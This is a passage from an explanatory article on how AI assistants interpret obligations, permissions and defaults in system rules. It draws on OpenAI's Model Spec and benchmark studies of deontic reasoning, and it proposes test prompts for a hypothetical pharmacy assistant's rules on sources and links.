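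Developers and users cannot override rules at the root and system levels, most of which are prohibitions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts these hard rules with defaults, which are the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Users can change some defaults only by explicit instruction, including those on truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI does not want to shift unnoticed. Context can also override guidelines, such as those on tone. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

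A default is an obligation with exceptions, whereas an option lets the assistant choose. The guideline against swearing is a default, so the assistant should not swear until the user overrides it. If the pharmacy's developer wrote "By default, include a link", the assistant would have to include one until a customer objected. If the developer wrote "Links are optional", the assistant could leave the link out without being asked.

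The Model Spec also contains an overlap of the kind that the first two pharmacy rules illustrate. The assistant "must strive to follow all applicable instructions", but typically it decides for itself which tools to use, if any. A tool here is a program the assistant can call, such as a web browser or a calculator. Three requests show how this works:

- A user asks for 17% of 240. The assistant has to answer and can do so with a calculator or without one, so the tool remains optional.
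- A user asks what a certain web page contains at this moment. The assistant cannot find out without opening it, so in this case the duty to follow the request removes the option.
- A user asks the assistant to look something up on the web, even though it could have answered from memory. The user has now made the tool part of the task, and the assistant has to use it.

The word "typically" keeps the second and third cases from contradicting the Model Spec. Without it, the Model Spec would always grant a freedom that many ordinary requests take away.

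When instructions at the same level conflict, OpenAI gives precedence to one in a later message if it contradicts an earlier instruction, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. This is a form of *lex posterior*. If the developer wrote "Links are optional" in a later message, the duty to name a source would still stand, because the permission does not contradict it. A later "Naming sources is optional in casual chat" would displace that duty for the question about champagne, unless the assistant suspected a mistake. The three pharmacy rules come in a single message, so this principle cannot rank them.

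When two root-level principles conflict, the assistant should default to inaction. This works if one of them is a prohibition, since doing nothing breaks no prohibition. It would not work for the pharmacy rules if applied to naming a source, because the duty forbids leaving the source out. For inaction to satisfy the duty, the assistant would have to decline to answer the question.

Suppose the developer has made links optional and a customer writes "No links, please." The developer almost certainly meant only that the pharmacy has no preference, so the assistant can follow the customer's. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with a higher-level instruction. If an option counted as conflicting with a prohibition, the developer's rule would prevail and the assistant could keep sending links. A developer can prevent this by adding "unless the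 customer states a preference" to the option. If a customer writes "Skip the sources", however, the request conflicts with the developer's duty to name a source, so the assistant should still name one.

OpenAI advises the people who draft the Model Spec to point out potential conflicts between rules, where practical, and show how to resolve them. For example, OpenAI forbids lying in one section and asks the assistant to be warm in another, and it explains that the assistant should be polite without telling white lies. The two rules are compatible, but a model might not infer this without the explanation. Many sections also include short examples of difficult borderline cases, usually with one response that complies and one that does not.

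### Does "must" imply "can choose to"?

Step 3 assumes that how a model reads a permission depends on the wording. Some evidence from older models supports this. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. The pairs covered 11 patterns of inference about obligations and permissions, with everyday content, content that contradicts common sense, and invented words.

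One pattern leads from an obligation to a permission, as in "It is obligatory to answer your question, so it is permitted to answer your question." GPT-4o, the model with the best overall score, gave the expected answer to only 57% of the 60 such problems. In one of them, the premise was that people must look after their health, and GPT-4o did not infer that they "can choose to" do so. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it gave the reason that having a choice would make taking care of one's health optional.

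Ozeki and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer as an error because they use "can choose to" as one of five ways to express permission, along with "permissible", "acceptable", "permitted" and "allowed". If the phrase means only that the act is not forbidden, the inference is valid. But someone who can choose to do a thing can normally also choose not to. On that reading the act is optional, so it cannot also be obligatory. The conclusion then contradicts the premise, and GPT-4o was right to reject it. A developer who writes "You can choose to include a link" would also want an assistant to read the phrase this way.

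The wording cannot explain all the errors, however. GPT-4o got 26 of the 60 problems wrong. If the five phrases were equally common, only 12 problems used "can choose to", so at least 14 of the errors involved phrases such as "permitted", where the inference does hold. When the prompt included one solved example of each pattern, GPT-4o got 11 wrong, and "can choose to" could account for all of them. Ozeki and colleagues print two of the remaining errors for this pattern, and both contain the phrase. All five models rejected the inference in one of them, which is about following the rules of a game.

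Ozeki and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was inconsistent, because it accepted every inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" but often rejected the logically equivalent inference from "obligatory" to "permitted". This criticism is fair for most of the phrases, but ordinary English offers an explanation for "can choose to". "You can choose to park here" means that you are free to park and free not to, whereas "You cannot choose to park here" normally denies only the freedom to park. A careful reader could therefore reject "You must park here, so you can choose to park here" and still accept "You cannot choose to park here, so you don't have to."

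The solved examples also changed how GPT-4o handled Ross's inference from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it". It accepted 24 of 40 such inferences without examples and none with them. The inference is valid in standard deontic logic, but the examples labelled it invalid. Ozeki and colleagues warn that such gains may come from matching surface patterns. The result is still useful to developers because it suggests that an example in the prompt can determine which of two readings a model adopts.

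OpenAI says it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so these scores don't show how often current models make such mistakes. The phrase "can choose to" is ambiguous regardless of the model.

### Tests with longer sets of rules

Single sentences are much easier to work with than a tax code. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems in which a model has to apply written rules to a case. The answer is either an amount, such as the federal income tax someone owes or an airline's baggage fee, or one of two outcomes, such as whether an immigration appeal succeeded.

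The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, which a computer then ran. For the second method, the researchers gave some prompts worked examples and others none. They report scores on small subsets of problems that they selected for difficulty:

| Subject | Hard problems | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
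| Federal tax, amount owed | 35 | 44.4% | o3, program without examples |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 90.8% | o3, program with examples |
| Federal tax, true or false | 30 | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct answer |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | GPT-5.1, direct answer |
| State housing law | 78 | 46.8 | GPT-5.1, program with examples |

The first two scores are percentages of correct amounts. The others are macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to performance on each of the two possible answers. Most of the figures are uncertain by 10 to 20 points in either direction because the subsets are small.

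The method often affected scores more than the choice of model did. On baggage fees, o3 scored 90.8% when its prompt included worked examples and 18.5% when it had to write a program without them. Many of the programs ran without an error message but gave the wrong answer, so a developer who has a model translate rules into code cannot assume the code is correct just because it runs.

These models are also out of date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and scheduled o3's withdrawal for August 2026. Even if the models were current, we could learn little about overlaps from their scores, because a wrong fee gets the same score whether the model misread an option, overlooked an exception or added up wrongly.

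*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) gives closer evidence of the mistake of treating an option as a duty. It used a small model, Mistral 7B, to find the rules in a university's policy documents and sort them into obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The model classified 87% of the 443 rules correctly but labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. In a separate test on leases, it recognised almost no permissions, because leases express them in phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to" and the model read "shall" as a duty.

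People also had trouble with the wording. When Kaewsawee and colleagues checked the labels human readers had assigned, they moved 12 rules out of the permissions category. Ten used "may" without granting permission, and the other two used "may not" to forbid something. A rule such as "Answers may not include links" can be misread in the same way, because it could forbid links or mean that some answers will lack them.

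PolicyKG then turns each rule into an automatic check on the university's records. The check reports a violation if a record lacks something obligatory, but not if it lacks something merely permitted. Applied to the pharmacy, such checks would handle the first overlap correctly. An answer that named the leaflet without linking to it would pass, because the program would check for the source and the link separately.

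Exceptions are more difficult. In one of the paper's examples, the registrar may waive a course prerequisite in cases of documented hardship. PolicyKG records this as a link between two rules, marked "overrides", and it produced 12 such links for the university. But it only stores the links, leaving a later program to reason with them. If the pharmacy's developer had decided that the rule on casual chat should take priority, the check would still report a violation whenever an answer about champagne and antibiotics lacked a source. The "overrides" label also doesn't show who decides. The registrar's permission to waive a prerequisite doesn't release a student from it until the registrar acts.

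OpenAI released a broader test in March 2026, with scenarios meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Among earlier models, those that reason before answering complied distinctly more often than those that do not. An overall score cannot show which kind of rule a model breaks, so a developer who wants to check how a model handles an overlap between rules still has to test that separately.

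None of these published results isolates the case where an obligation overlaps with an option. In Ozeki and colleagues' work, each inference from a norm started from a single rule. PolicyKG classified rules one at a time, and Dou and colleagues scored only final answers.

### Test prompts for the pharmacy

It is harder to catch an assistant treating links as obligatory than one might expect. If it links in every answer, it may believe that it has to, or it may simply be using its freedom in the same way each time. Both are consistent with the rules. The developer needs situations in which the mistaken belief leads to a wrong answer:

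- Give the assistant the text of a printed leaflet with no web address, and ask about the dose. It should answer and name the leaflet. If it refuses, apologises for breaking a rule or makes up an address, it is treating the link as a duty.
- Show it a draft answer that names the leaflet without a link, and ask whether the draft follows the rules. It should approve the draft.
- Ask it to list everything an answer about medicines has to contain. The list should include a source but no link.

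Other prompts can reveal whether it drops the duty because one way of fulfilling it is optional:

- Ask about the dose and add "Please don't send links." The assistant should name the leaflet in words. One that has merged sources and links in its reading of the rules will leave out both.
- Show it a draft that gives a dose and links to the map of branches but names no source. It should reject the draft.
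- Ask "Since links are optional, can you leave out where this comes from?" It should decline.

To test the true conflict, the developer can ask about champagne and antibiotics in the middle of a joking conversation, and then ask for a good song for the couple's first dance. The assistant has to give a source for the first answer but not for the second. If it insists on giving one for the song, it has extended the duty beyond medicines.

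Running every prompt with the rules in a different order is also a useful test. The developer issued the rules together, so their order should not matter. If the assistant names a source only when the rule on medicines comes last, it is probably treating the last rule as the most recent, and the statement of priority needs to be clearer. Similarly, replacing "optional" with "you may include it or leave it out" should not change which answers it accepts.

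One correct answer to each prompt proves little, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose an assistant omits the source in 5% of its answers to a certain prompt, and that the runs are independent. The probability that 20 runs all include the source is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

Developers may want a second model to grade that many answers. That model can misread the rules in the same two ways, and if it treats links as obligatory, it will fail an assistant that is working correctly. Developers can first test it on the two draft answers above. It should pass the leaflet without a link and fail the map without a source.
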